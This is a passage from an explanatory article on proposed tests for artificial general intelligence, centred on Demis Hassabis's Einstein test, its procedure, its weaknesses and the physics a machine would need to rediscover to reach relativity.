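# Tests for artificial general intelligence proposed by AI lab leaders

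## What a test for general intelligence has to show

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence that matches human ability across the whole range of cognitive tasks, unlike narrow systems such as chess programs, which do only one kind of task well. Several companies say they aim to build AGI, and the heads of some of them have proposed concrete tests for whether a machine has achieved it. The best known comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Other proposed tests measure whether a system can make new discoveries, earn money, or perform thousands of different tasks competently.

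The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in 1997, before the AI labs existed, in an article on automated arms production that almost nobody noticed. Around 2002, a group of researchers needed a title for a book about machines with general ability. "Artificial intelligence" was by then used for spam filters, and Shane Legg suggested putting "general" in the middle. Legg later co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, as the Chinese technology site Huxiu (虎嗅) recounts in *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026).

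### Why a definition does not settle the question

Whether an AI is "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" depends mostly on which humans and tasks are chosen, and on how much time and help each side gets. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI in economic terms, as highly autonomous systems that do better than humans at most economically valuable work. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), a proposal by thirty-three researchers, compares AI with a well-educated adult on a collection of cognitive tasks. It distinguishes human-level AI from economically valuable AI and from superintelligence, which clearly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The researcher François Chollet instead measures how efficiently a system learns skills it has never practised.

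The same machine can therefore count as AGI under one definition and not under another. In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) used evidence from 2024 and 2025 to check the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim was checked against five families of definitions. Definitions based on task performance supported it, while those based on a ladder of capabilities, psychological testing or learning efficiency did not. Economic definitions could not settle the question without evidence that machines were replacing labour. The disagreement between definitions is real enough, but Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, so the exercise illustrates that disagreement more than it measures it.

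The disagreement over what counts as AGI broke out in public in September 2026, when OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, welcomed the audience to "the AGI era", and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither of them had named a definition, a test or a threshold. ARC Prize, which had run one of the most impressive evaluations of the model, declined to call it AGI, although all of them had much the same results available.

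### Turing's substitute

An operational test replaces a verbal definition with a procedure and specifies which result counts as a pass. The classic example comes from the British mathematician Alan Turing, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). Turing thought that asking "Can machines think?" would lead to a dispute over ordinary usage, which an opinion poll could settle, so he replaced the question with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. A machine then takes the man's place, and the test is whether the interrogator is wrong as often as before. In the version that became standard, the interrogator has to tell a machine from a human being.

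People who disagree about what thinking is can still agree on who won Turing's imitation game. Turing saw no need for them to settle on a definition first. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes him telling a radio audience in 1952, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking". But a result in the game answers only the question he substituted for "Can machines think?", and somebody still has to argue that the two questions have the same answer.

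That argument has become less convincing for conversation. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2026) had interrogators chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at once and then pick the human. They picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time. In a repeat with fifteen-minute games, they picked its successor GPT-5 59% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, only 23% of the time in the shorter games, so they were not just guessing. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) expected a model to do worse in Finnish, among Finns and with no time limit, but their judges were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3.

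The interrogators' methods explain why so few people take these results for AGI. Only about one game in eight included questions of knowledge or reasoning, the kind Turing had in mind. Most interrogators made small talk and judged by tone, and not knowing something was one of the better signs that a witness was human. "Increasingly, it's measuring humanlikeness," Bergen said of the test in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*. Kaber, Bartneck and colleagues (2025), who kept closely to Turing's own rules, found only one participant who mistook the model for the human, and they consider it premature to say that a model has passed. Even so, conversation is hard to defend as the threshold when OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5 well before Brockman spoke of an AGI era.

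These experiments also show that a test's procedure has to be specified in detail. GPT-4.5 reached 73% when instructed to play an introverted young person who uses slang, but only 36% when simply instructed to seem human. The software around a model can also change its score. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) that puts a system in unfamiliar game-like environments without telling it the rules. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the organisers' standard software and 99.9% with software that let it keep its earlier reasoning from one step to the next. Both scores are genuine, but if the pass mark were 90%, the model would fail with the first setup and pass with the second, so the rules would need to say beforehand which software is allowed.

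### Sufficient, necessary, or only evidence

A person who proposes a test for AGI may be making any of three claims.

The strongest claim made for such a test is that any system that passes it is AGI. A single system that passes without general intelligence would refute this claim. The philosopher Ned Block imagined such a system for Turing's game, a machine that converses perfectly by looking up a stored reply to every possible input. Nobody could build it. By one calculation cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *The Turing Test*, a table for a conversation of fifty exchanges would need about 10^22278 entries, far more than the observable universe could hold. But the article concedes that this does not rule out every other kind of mimicry, and the kinds that need fewer resources are the ones that matter in practice.

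A proposer may also claim that passing is necessary, meaning that anything that fails is not AGI. A general intelligence that fails the test would disprove this claim. It might, for instance, refuse to play games of pretence or live too differently from us to make small talk. Turing considered the objection that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does, and he called the objection "a very strong one". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science accordingly treats Turing's game as a sufficient but not a necessary condition for thinking.

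The most modest claim is that a pass is evidence, and the Stanford entry favors this reading of Turing. The strength of the evidence depends on the chance that a system with general intelligence would pass, divided by the chance that a system without it would. If those chances are 80% and 8%, a pass multiplies the odds that the system is AGI by ten. Someone who started with odds of 1 to 20 should then move to 1 to 2, which is still less than an even chance.

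### False passes and false fails

A false pass occurs when a system without general intelligence passes the test, and a false fail occurs when a system with general intelligence fails it. Driving tests produce both kinds of error. If 70 of 100 learners are safe drivers, an easy test, such as one drive round a quiet block, might pass all 70 of them and 20 of the 30 unsafe drivers. A harder test that adds a motorway at night, a hill start on ice and a rule that one mistake means failure might pass only 2 of the unsafe drivers but fail 30 of the safe ones.

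| | Safe drivers who pass | Unsafe drivers who pass (false passes) | Safe drivers who fail (false fails) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy test | 70 | 20 | 0 |
| Hard test | 40 | 2 | 30 |

Passing the hard driving test is good evidence that someone drives safely, since 40 of the 42 people who pass do. Failing it is very weak evidence that someone drives unsafely, because more than half of the 58 people who fail are safe drivers. Making the test harder has reduced false passes but increased false fails, and a test for AGI involves the same trade-off. A proposer who calls a pass sufficient for AGI needs to avoid false passes, and one who calls it necessary needs to avoid false fails.

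A better test, as opposed to a harder one, can reduce both wrong passes and wrong failures. Repeating a test with different skilled examiners makes a lucky pass arbitrarily unlikely. But a learner driver who has memorised the examiner's route will still pass every time the test is repeated on that route.

### What a language model has already read

Memorised routes are a serious worry with language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, trained to predict text. During training, it assigns a probability to each word or fragment that might come next in a passage, and the training program adjusts the numbers slightly to make the actual continuation more probable. After trillions of these adjustments, the model can continue almost any text plausibly and has absorbed much of what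 the training texts were about. Developers then train it further, using examples of good answers and rewards for successful results, so that it answers questions and carries out tasks.

Each model has a knowledge cutoff, the date its training data ends, and has no information about later events unless someone supplies it. Jones and Bergen had to put recent news into the instructions for their games, since a witness unaware of last month's headlines would have revealed itself as a machine.

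The cutoff matters because a model may have already read the answer to the examiner's question. Modern training data contain many copies of Einstein's equations, along with textbooks that derive them line by line. A present-day model that writes out the equations may have reasoned its way to them or may be repeating what it has read, and its output looks the same either way. In terms of the ratio above, a system without general intelligence would be about as likely to pass as a system with it, so a pass barely changes the odds. Ordinary benchmarks are open to the same suspicion because their fixed questions and answers tend to end up on the internet. An examiner can move the cutoff back to before the answer existed, as Hassabis proposes, or ask for something that nobody has found yet.

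### Jagged intelligence

A short driving test also works well because human abilities tend to occur together. Someone who can join a motorway safely can almost certainly read a road sign, so the examiner tests a few skills and infers the rest.

That inference is unsafe with current AI. Researchers use the term "jagged intelligence" for very strong performance on some tasks alongside failures on easier ones, and GPT-6 Astra was a good example. The technology writer Wu Jiangfeng (吴绛枫, 2026) reported in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* that it scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of problems that challenge professional mathematicians, but 41.4% on AutomationBench, whose tasks resemble ordinary office procedures. Few people who could do the first would fail at more than half of the second. The length of the tasks the model could complete alone also depended on how reliably it had to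 succeed. According to Huxiu, it could handle tasks of about twelve hours at a 50% success rate, but only seventy minutes at 80%.

Uneven abilities make both false passes and false failures more likely. A system may pass a test built on a single impressive feat because that feat happens to be one of its strengths. If a test requires one particular ability, it could fail a system that is weak in that area but otherwise as capable as any person. Using a broad set of tasks reduces the risk, but someone still has to decide which tasks to include and the lowest acceptable score on any of them.

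### Why the lab leaders' own tests matter

Tests for AGI proposed by the heads of AI companies can move money, unlike those philosophers have proposed for decades, partly because company heads also make forecasts. The meaning of a forecast depends on the test behind it, and small changes of wording can move the date a long way. In an older survey of experts cited by Aguilera Briones, the median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers was 2047, while the experts did not reach even odds on the full automation of labour until 2116. Those dates are now out of date, but a gap of about seventy years between two such similar descriptions is a good reason to ask what a forecaster means by AGI. People inside one company can differ as well. Around the launch of GPT-6 Astra, one OpenAI executive said AGI would arrive by the end of the year, another said the company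 was 80% of the way there, and Brockman said AGI had become more of a spiritual concept.

AGI has also appeared in contracts, most prominently in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, under which achieving AGI would trigger certain terms. The companies later replaced that condition with a fixed period.

The proposers also have a stake in the result. OpenAI raises capital on the promise of AGI, and Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use to pursue it. Aguilera Briones compares a threshold proposed by an interested party to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates, which may be technically sound but still needs checking by someone else. A company gains from a low threshold if it wants investors to believe AGI is close, but has reason to prefer a high one if it expects regulators to step in once AGI arrives.

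## The Einstein test: what Demis Hassabis asks for and how it would be run

Demis Hassabis thinks others in the industry have set the threshold for AGI too low. "There's been a lot of watering down of that definition," he told TIME in April 2025, naming fundraising as one reason. In the same interview, Perrigo's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military* (2025), he offered his own test, asking whether an AI that knew only as much as Einstein did "in the 1900s" could have arrived at general relativity.

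Hassabis trained as a neuroscientist, co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins. According to 虎嗅网's *DeepMind往事* (2026), he ran Google DeepMind until August 2026, when he stepped down to concentrate on Isomorphic Labs, a company that uses AI to find drugs. He describes himself as a scientist first, and his test reflects this. When Perrigo remarked that rival company heads define AGI by economically valuable labour, while Hassabis was describing a scientist, Hassabis agreed and said that existing AI could not generate hypotheses.

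### One idea, several cutoffs

Hassabis has repeated the idea several times since, with varying details. At the All-In Summit, a technology conference held in September 2025, he suggested that someone "give one of these modern AI systems a knowledge cutoff of 1901". The target was special relativity, Einstein's 1905 theory of space, time and motion (transcript in The Singju Post, *Demis Hassabis on AI, Creativity, and a Golden Age of Science*, 2025). He gave his fullest account in a conversation with his Google colleague James Manyika, published in the journal *Dædalus* as *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026). In that version, the cutoff is 1910 and the target is general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915.

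The best-known version dates from the week of the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Hassabis proposed to "train an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911", in the wording of Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* (2026). That article places the remark at the summit in New Delhi, while Zaruko's blog post *The Einstein Test* (2026) places it in an interview in Bangalore. By May he seems to have gone back to a 1901 cutoff and special relativity, judging by an online summary of another interview, *Demis Hassabis on AGI’s Imminent Arrival and AI’s Scientific Transformation* (2026).

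| When | Source | Knowledge up to | Theory to find | What a pass would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Perrigo | "the 1900s" | General relativity | "My test for" having all human cognitive capabilities |
| September 2025 | The Singju Post | 1901 | Special relativity | "perhaps we're nearing an AGI" |
| Early 2026 | Hassabis and Manyika | 1910 | General relativity | The system meets one of several requirements |
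| February 2026 | Asia Business Daily | 1911 | General relativity | An indicator of true AGI (the newspaper's paraphrase) |
| May 2026 | Summary of an interview | 1901 | Special relativity | A creative leap that current systems lack (the summary's paraphrase) |

In October 2026 Hassabis told *The Wall Street Journal* that he now expected AGI within two to three years. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, describes the 1911 test but doesn't quote him on it. A longer account of the interview, 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), doesn't mention the test. The October reports are therefore good evidence of his forecast and his definition, but poor evidence that he restated the test.

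Hassabis offers the dates as examples, but they would matter a great deal to anyone running the test because they determine what is in the system's training data. With a 1901 cutoff, the data would contain nothing on special relativity, and the system would have to discover it. With a cutoff of 1910 or 1911, the data would include Einstein's 1905 paper and several years of discussion of it, and the system would have to extend the theory to gravity. The choice between 1910 and 1911 also matters. In 1911 Einstein published a paper on how gravity bends light, an early step towards the general theory, and "up to 1911" could include or exclude it.

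### Why Einstein

Hassabis defines AGI as "a system that exhibits all the cognitive capabilities the human mind has". He takes the human mind as his reference because the brain is the "only existence proof" we have that general intelligence is possible. (An existence proof, in mathematics, shows that something exists, often by producing an example of it.)

Hassabis told Manyika that the brain architecture average people have also produced history's great artists, scientists and philosophers, and that we won't know for sure that we have built a fully general system until it matches everything we know that architecture can do. That includes discovering relativity, so the test does too. The definition by thirty-three researchers that compares AI with a well-educated adult would leave relativity out, since hardly any well-educated adult could have discovered it. Taken literally, Hassabis's standard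 is one that no single person, not even Einstein, meets.

Hassabis also appeals to the theory of computation. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any algorithm, given enough time and memory. He regards the brain as a biological approximation to one, so in principle it could learn anything a computer can compute. He accepts that every real system has to specialise to some degree, because time, memory and information are limited. The comparison is weak support for calling the brain generally intelligent, since an ordinary laptop also approximates a Turing machine and nobody calls it generally intelligent. The brain is impressive because of what people have learned to do with it in one lifetime from limited evidence, and we know about that from history rather than the theory of computation.

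Hassabis demands consistency as well as the ability to make discoveries. At the All-In Summit he called it "a nonsense" to describe chatbots as PhD-level intelligences. He said they had some abilities at that level but could slip up on school mathematics or simple counting if a question was phrased a certain way. In *Dædalus* he added that a human mathematician would not behave like that. Models have improved a good deal since then, although the uneven results of GPT-6 Astra suggest that the problem remained in September 2026. The Einstein test does little to check for consistency, since a machine could find general relativity and still be unable to plan a week of meals.

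### The argument behind the test

Hassabis has not laid out his reasoning step by step, but his shorter remarks suggest an argument like this:

1. A system that has read nothing from after the cutoff cannot be recalling the theory, so if it produces the theory, it has discovered it.
2. Discovering the theory takes a creative leap.
3. Only a general intelligence can make such leaps.
4. Therefore a system that passes the test is AGI.

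If the three premises are true, the conclusion follows, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject at least one of them.

The first premise holds only as far as the examiners can keep information from after the cutoff from reaching the system, which researchers call leakage. Leakage can happen through a misdated document, later training by people who know the theory, the wording of the question, or a grader who reads too much into half an answer.

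The second premise is about the history of physics. Hassabis says that great scientists differ from good ones in making intuitive leaps, perhaps by spotting a pattern in one subject that resembles a problem in another. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026), a position paper from Google DeepMind, defends the premise in more detail, using general relativity as its case study. It borrows the philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between three kinds of inference. Someone who knows that rain wets the pavement, and hears that it has rained, can deduce that the pavement is wet. Someone who has seen many rainy days and many wet pavements can infer the general rule, which is induction. Someone who sees a wet pavement can guess at an explanation, such as rain, which Peirce called abduction.

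Zahavy argues that Einstein could not have reached general relativity by induction, because there was too little observational data to generalise from. He could not have deduced its axioms either, because deduction starts from axioms. That leaves abduction, which Einstein pictured as a jump from experience to axioms. Zahavy thinks a language model could plausibly do the deductive work given Einstein's assumptions, but that it is "structurally incapable" of the jump that produced them. The test could refute this claim. If a language model with a 1911 cutoff arrived at general relativity, then either language models can make such a jump or the theory did not require one.

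The third premise has the least support, and DeepMind's own history gives a reason to doubt it. In 2016 its program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, and move 37 of the second game went against centuries of human practice. The move was original by any ordinary standard, yet AlphaGo could only play Go. Hassabis answers that there are levels of creativity, and that finding a new strategy ranks well below inventing a game as elegant as Go. He may be right, but if a narrow system can be creative at one level, the claim that no narrow system could be creative at the next needs an argument.

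In *Dædalus*, Hassabis lists the weaknesses of language models in reasoning, memory, consistency and continual learning (the ability to keep learning after training ends), and says that developers would have to fix all of them before a system could pass a test like his. If he is right, a pass would be evidence of several abilities besides creativity. His claim is a reasonable guess about what years of theoretical physics require of a person, but whether it holds for machines is an empirical question.

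### Does he think a pass is enough?

In the TIME interview, Hassabis's phrase "My test for that" reads most naturally as a claim that any system that passes is AGI, and Zaruko's blog post interprets it that way. He was more guarded at the All-In Summit, where he called discovery "one of the tests" and said a pass would mean that "perhaps" AGI was near.

Manyika asked Hassabis whether we would recognise AGI by a battery of tests or by an intuitive leap like move 37. "I think you need both," Hassabis replied. He would want to see several obvious examples of invention, such as new physics or a conjecture mathematicians find deeply meaningful, before a system could "start even being a candidate". He would then want an exhaustive search for flaws and holes.

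On this account, the ability to make such discoveries is necessary for AGI but not sufficient. Hassabis therefore does not need the third premise. A narrow machine that found general relativity would not be a counterexample, because it would fail the search for flaws. But the test could produce false fails, where a general intelligence does not pass. Hassabis reduces this risk by presenting general relativity as one example of how to test for the ability. A system that failed to find relativity but produced another theory of similar depth would presumably still count as a candidate.

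The test also makes his forecasts more specific. In September 2025 he said AGI was five to ten years away. At Stanford in June 2026 he said it would come around 2030, give or take a year, according to the transcript that McDowell (2026) published, and by October his estimate was two to three years. Nothing in the October coverage suggests that he has relaxed his standard. If he still holds it, he is predicting that by 2028 or 2029 a machine will be able to make discoveries on the scale of relativity and will be consistent enough to withstand a search for its weaknesses.

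### A written procedure

Hassabis describes the test in a sentence or two each time and leaves others to work out how to run it. Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld had already drawn up a procedure in *The Einstein Test* in January 2025, three months before the TIME interview, using the name people now give his version. In May 2026 the three published a shorter revision with two computer scientists.

It is harder to say who had the idea first. An Effective Altruism Forum post with no visible date, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, quotes Hassabis as saying that he "always had as a benchmark for AGI" the ability to invent hypotheses. The quotation includes relativity as an example but no cutoff year. In the 2026 revision, the group acknowledges that others, including Hassabis, suggested similar ideas while it was working on its own. It seems most likely that they came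 up with the idea independently, because it follows naturally from the existence of knowledge cutoffs.

Benrimoh and colleagues restrict the test to what they call creative and disruptive insights. The main concepts of such an insight do not appear in any appreciable form in earlier writing, and later writing shows that they changed human affairs. The insight need not come from one person, so quantum mechanics, which many people built up over years, would count. The researchers exclude penicillin because chance played too large a part in its discovery, and the periodic table because they attribute it to exhaustive search. They prefer physics and mathematics, where examiners are most likely to be able to tell whether two differently expressed theories are equivalent.

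A committee drawn from the relevant science, the history of science and AI then runs the test. The developers first submit their system's specification and training method, and the committee checks that neither favours a particular answer. The committee reveals which discovery it has chosen only after this check. This order keeps the developers from adjusting the system to the problem, but they could still guess the discovery, because few meet the criteria and the test's name suggests relativity.

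The committee next supplies the data, which should include everything available before the discovery and nothing from after it. The system trains on this data and can consult it during the test. Benrimoh and colleagues also allow real or simulated sensory input, a simulated period of development, and teams of AIs that cooperate or compete, because human scientists have senses and colleagues too. They acknowledge that the machine has one advantage over Einstein, since nobody in 1905 could have read everything.

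No finished AI product can take the test, because telling a current model to pretend that the year is 1904 does not remove what it learned in training. Developers have to train a new system from scratch on the old material, and another for each discovery with a different cutoff. The test therefore evaluates a method for building AI. Anyone who concludes from it that a present-day system is intelligent must also argue that the same method produces the same ability when applied to modern data. Benrimoh and colleagues suggest that it should, because an AI's potential lies in its architecture or method of construction, much as a human's lies in the design of the brain.

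### Asking the question without giving the answer

The system has to be given a problem to work on. Historians of science would have to establish what puzzled the discoverers before they made their discoveries, and the examiners would put those puzzles to the system without presupposing the solution. Benrimoh and colleagues do not want the system to be given any hint that an answer even exists. If Zahavy is right about where the difficulty lies, this is the most delicate part of the test, because a question that gave away Einstein's assumptions would leave only the part that a language model can plausibly do.

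Their own example shows how easily a question can give away part of the answer. For special relativity, they suggest asking the system to explain time dilation or the behaviour of light. Time dilation, the slowing of a moving clock as measured by someone at rest, is one of the theory's predictions, and nobody in 1904 had observed it. Asking the system to explain it would reveal that it happens, which is a large part of what Einstein worked out. The 2026 revision repeats the example.

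### Experiments on request

Many discoveries depended on experiments, and the results of some would be missing from the data. A team separate from the developers therefore answers the system's requests for experiments. If scientists of the period could have done an experiment, the team supplies the result. Otherwise, the team tells the system that they could not have done it, and the system may invent the apparatus needed. The team can also refuse an experiment that would cost far more than the original discovery did, because the test is meant to examine, among other things, how the system manages limited resources.

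The rule about the period is meant to keep later experiments from revealing the theory, but it leaves a gap. In 1919 astronomers measured how much the Sun bends starlight, using telescopes and photographic plates of a kind that existed well before 1911. A system working on gravity could ask for that measurement and receive a result that Einstein did not have until four years after he finished his theory. The committee might refuse because of the cost, since Einstein found the theory without an eclipse expedition, but the rule leaves that decision to the committee.

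### When it ends, and what counts as success

The run ends when the system concludes that it has succeeded, gives a wrong answer, or reports that it cannot solve the problem. Benrimoh and colleagues consider the last option essential because a machine that could not give up might run forever. They compare this ability to a person's sense that a line of work is leading nowhere.

Examiners who strictly applied the rule about wrong answers would have stopped Einstein and failed him in 1913, when he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published a theory of gravity with the wrong equations. Einstein defended the theory for about two years before he abandoned it and found the right equations. A fairer rule would let the system publish, find its own mistakes and carry on, up to a time limit.

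To pass, the system has to produce a set of ideas "formally equivalent" to the historical theory, or one that includes it. The system could therefore pass with a theory that looks different from the original. In the 1920s, for example, Werner Heisenberg and Erwin Schrödinger developed versions of quantum mechanics whose mathematics looked entirely different but turned out to be equivalent. Special relativity is harder to judge, because in 1904 Hendrik Lorentz published nearly the same equations as part of a theory that kept the ether, the invisible medium that most physicists thought carried light. A system that tidied up Lorentz's equations and kept the ether would match Einstein's predictions without his central idea. The committee would need to decide beforehand whether such a system passes.

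Benrimoh and colleagues also consider partial credit, such as a score for how accurately the system's theory predicts an orbit or a particle's mass. They warn that it is hard to tell how close an unfinished line of thought has come to a discovery.

### What the procedure leaves open

Both versions deliberately leave the technical specifications for a mixed group of experts to settle. The 2026 revision lists what the organisers still have to decide: limits on time and resources, how to choose the experts and the discoveries, how to assemble the old data, rules for judging the answer, and how many discoveries a system must reproduce and of what kind. It also describes keeping later information out of the data as a significant challenge.

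Any of these choices could change the result. Einstein took about eight years to get from his first ideas about gravity to the finished theory, and nobody knows how to convert that into an amount of computing time. Benrimoh and colleagues would scale the resources to the discovery, and they expect people to argue over what is reasonable. They say that one discovery would be a remarkable feat and that five or ten would be extraordinary, but they set no pass mark, so the Einstein test is still a detailed proposal.

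### Offered as a test of superintelligence

In their 2025 paper, Benrimoh and colleagues present the test as a way to identify candidates for superintelligence, and they mention AGI as a separate goal with its own benchmarks. They reason that a machine that reproduces one of the great discoveries has at least matched the best human minds of the past, and so has the potential to surpass them. In their 2026 revision, they drop superintelligence from their aims and ask whether AI can produce transformative science. Hassabis is the one who connects the test to AGI, and he can do so because his definition of AGI already includes the best that human brains have achieved.

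The 2025 argument has a weak point where it moves from matching Einstein to surpassing him. A machine that equals Einstein at one task has not exceeded him at it, and its result is no evidence about the many other tasks on which a superintelligence would have to beat the best people. The paper claims only that a pass would strongly indicate the possibility of superintelligence. In a planned second stage, the winners would train on all current knowledge and attempt unsolved problems.

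They also caution against reading too much into a failure. Today's AI learns best from very large amounts of good data, and the world of 1905 had produced far less text than ours. A system might fail for lack of training data and still make great discoveries when trained on everything written since. They expect only that some of the systems that go on to become superintelligent would also pass. They therefore treat a pass as strong evidence but a fail as weak evidence. Hassabis has to take a fail much more seriously because he requires this kind of creativity of any AGI.

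## What a machine would have to discover to reach relativity

Special relativity describes space and time for observers moving at steady speeds, and general relativity extends it to gravity. Discovering them would be very different tasks for a machine, because several physicists had most of the pieces of special relativity by 1901, while nobody but Einstein was close to general relativity until the last few weeks of its development.

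### The speed of light

Ordinary speeds add. A passenger who walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30 passes the platform at 31. In the 1860s James Clerk Maxwell wrote equations for electricity and magnetism whose solutions include waves. These waves are light, and their speed, about 300,000 kilometres per second, follows from two constants measurable on a laboratory bench. But the equations don't include the speed of the light's source or of the person measuring it, so it was unclear what that speed was relative to.

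Most physicists answered that the speed of light was relative to the ether. The Earth moves round the Sun at 30 kilometres per second, so an ether wind should blow past it, and a beam of light should take slightly longer to go out and back along the wind than across it. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley split a beam, sent the halves along perpendicular paths of about 11 metres and brought them together again, where they formed a pattern of bright and dark bands. Turning the apparatus should have shifted the pattern by 0.4 of a band, but the shift they saw was less than a twentieth of that.

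Lorentz preserved the ether theory by proposing that objects shrink in the direction they move through the ether, by a factor of √(1 − v²/c²), where v is the object's speed and c is the speed of light. This shortens the Earth's diameter by about 6 centimetres, just enough to hide the ether wind. He also found that Maxwell's equations kept nearly the same form for a moving body if he replaced the time t with a "local time", t − vx/c², that varies with position x. Lorentz regarded local time as a mathematical aid. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré gave it a meaning in 1900, when he pointed out that if moving observers set their clocks by exchanging light signals, the clocks would show local time.

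Einstein started from two postulates. The laws of physics are the same for all observers moving at steady velocities, and light in a vacuum has the same speed for all of them. If speeds simply add, the postulates contradict each other. Einstein removed the contradiction by giving up the assumption that all observers share one time. An observer moving at speed v then assigns an event the time

t′ = (t − vx/c²) / √(1 − v²/c²)

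and two speeds u and v combine to (u + v)/(1 + uv/c²). If u is the speed of light, the result is c whatever v may be. For the passenger on the train, the correction is about three parts in ten million billion, which is why nobody had noticed it. Poincaré had called t′ "fictitious time", as Zahavy recounts, while for Einstein it was simply time.

### What a 1901 cutoff leaves to find

A machine with a 1901 cutoff would begin with Maxwell's equations, the Michelson-Morley result, Lorentz's ideas of length contraction and local time, and Poincaré's work on synchronising clocks. It would also have the puzzle that opens Einstein's paper. If you move a magnet towards a coil of wire, or the coil towards the magnet, the same current flows, yet physicists explained the two cases differently. Examiners could give the machine that puzzle without mentioning clocks, whereas asking it to explain time dilation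 would give it a hint.

The machine would still have to work out the exact equations, then discard the ether and treat t′ as real time, which Lorentz did not do. Djajadikerta, in *Designing AI for Disruptive Science*, notes that Lorentz's and Einstein's theories explained the known data about equally well at first, so a grader would have to judge how the machine interprets its equations.

John Norton, a historian of physics at the University of Pittsburgh, writes in *Einstein, Nordström and the early demise of scalar, Lorentz-covariant theories of gravitation* that few doubt Lorentz, Poincaré and others would have reached something much like special relativity without Einstein. A machine that passed this version of the test would have made a real discovery, but one that physicists were a few years from making.

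Researchers cannot test today's models on the same step simply by disguising it. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) describes an experiment in which a small open model had to say which of two theories was a reinterpretation of the other. When every symbol was renamed, the model fell to chance or below on the other episodes but still scored 100% on relativity, because the factor √(1 − v²/c²) reveals the theory whatever letters it contains.

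### Gravity and the accelerating box

Special relativity conflicted with Newton's theory of gravity, in which the Sun pulls on the Earth instantly, because "instantly" has no agreed meaning when observers disagree about time. The repair looked easy because, as Norton explains in *Einstein for Everyone*, there were many ways to add a delay of about eight minutes, the time light takes to reach us from the Sun. Poincaré and Hermann Minkowski each published an amended law between 1905 and 1908. Minkowski calculated his law's effect on the planets and found it too small for astronomers to tell whether the law was right.

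Einstein disliked these repairs because he thought all bodies should fall exactly alike, though others considered the differences negligible. In the simplest repair, the falling acceleration of a body moving sideways at speed v is multiplied by 1 − v²/c². A rifle bullet would lose about one part in 90 billion of its acceleration, and a hot gas would fall very slightly slower than a cold one. Norton, in a 2005 version of the Nordström study, says Einstein had "only the slenderest of grounds" for rejecting every theory of this kind, and other physicists soon built ones without the defect.

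In 1907 Einstein had what he later called the happiest thought of his life, that a person in free fall does not feel their own weight. He turned it into a thought experiment about a physicist who wakes in a closed box in empty space while something pulls the box upwards with steady acceleration. Everything the physicist drops falls to the floor at the same rate, whatever it is made of. Einstein declared that the physicist is in a real gravitational field. This equivalence principle let him work out the effects of gravity from what happens in the box. A ray of light crossing the box curves downwards as seen from inside, so gravity should bend light. Clocks near the floor run slower than clocks near the ceiling, so gravity should also slow clocks.

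Both results appeared in a review article that Einstein wrote in 1907. He then published nothing on gravity until 1911, according to the University of Helsinki, when he realised that astronomers could look for the bending in starlight that passes close to the Sun. He predicted 0.83 arcseconds. (An arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree.)

### Is the 1911 paper in or out?

Einstein's 1907 article already contains the equivalence principle, and the machine would have read it whether the cutoff falls before or after his 1911 paper, so the choice between those cutoffs matters less than it seems.

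| Data up to the end of | Already in the data | Left to find |
|---|---|---|
| 1901 | Michelson-Morley, Lorentz's contraction and local time, Poincaré on clocks, the mathematics of curved spaces | Special relativity, then everything below |
| 1906 | Special relativity | The equivalence principle, then everything below |
| 1910 | The equivalence principle, slowed clocks, bent light, Minkowski's four-dimensional spacetime | Gravity as curved spacetime, and its equations |
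| 1911 | Einstein's figure for starlight near the Sun | Gravity as curved spacetime, and its equations |

With either of Hassabis's later dates, the training data would include Einstein's own first steps towards general relativity. To test whether the machine could make the whole discovery, an examiner would have to end the data at the close of 1906, but that would also exclude Minkowski's spacetime, which Einstein needed. A neater solution would be to keep the 1911 cutoff and remove the two Einstein papers by hand, along with anything that discusses them. This should be feasible, since few physicists took up Einstein's ideas about gravity before 1912.

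### The mathematics of curvature

By 1912 Einstein knew what he wanted the theory to do but lacked the mathematics. He asked his friend Marcel Grossmann for help, and Grossmann led him to the work of Bernhard Riemann and Gregorio Ricci on curved spaces.

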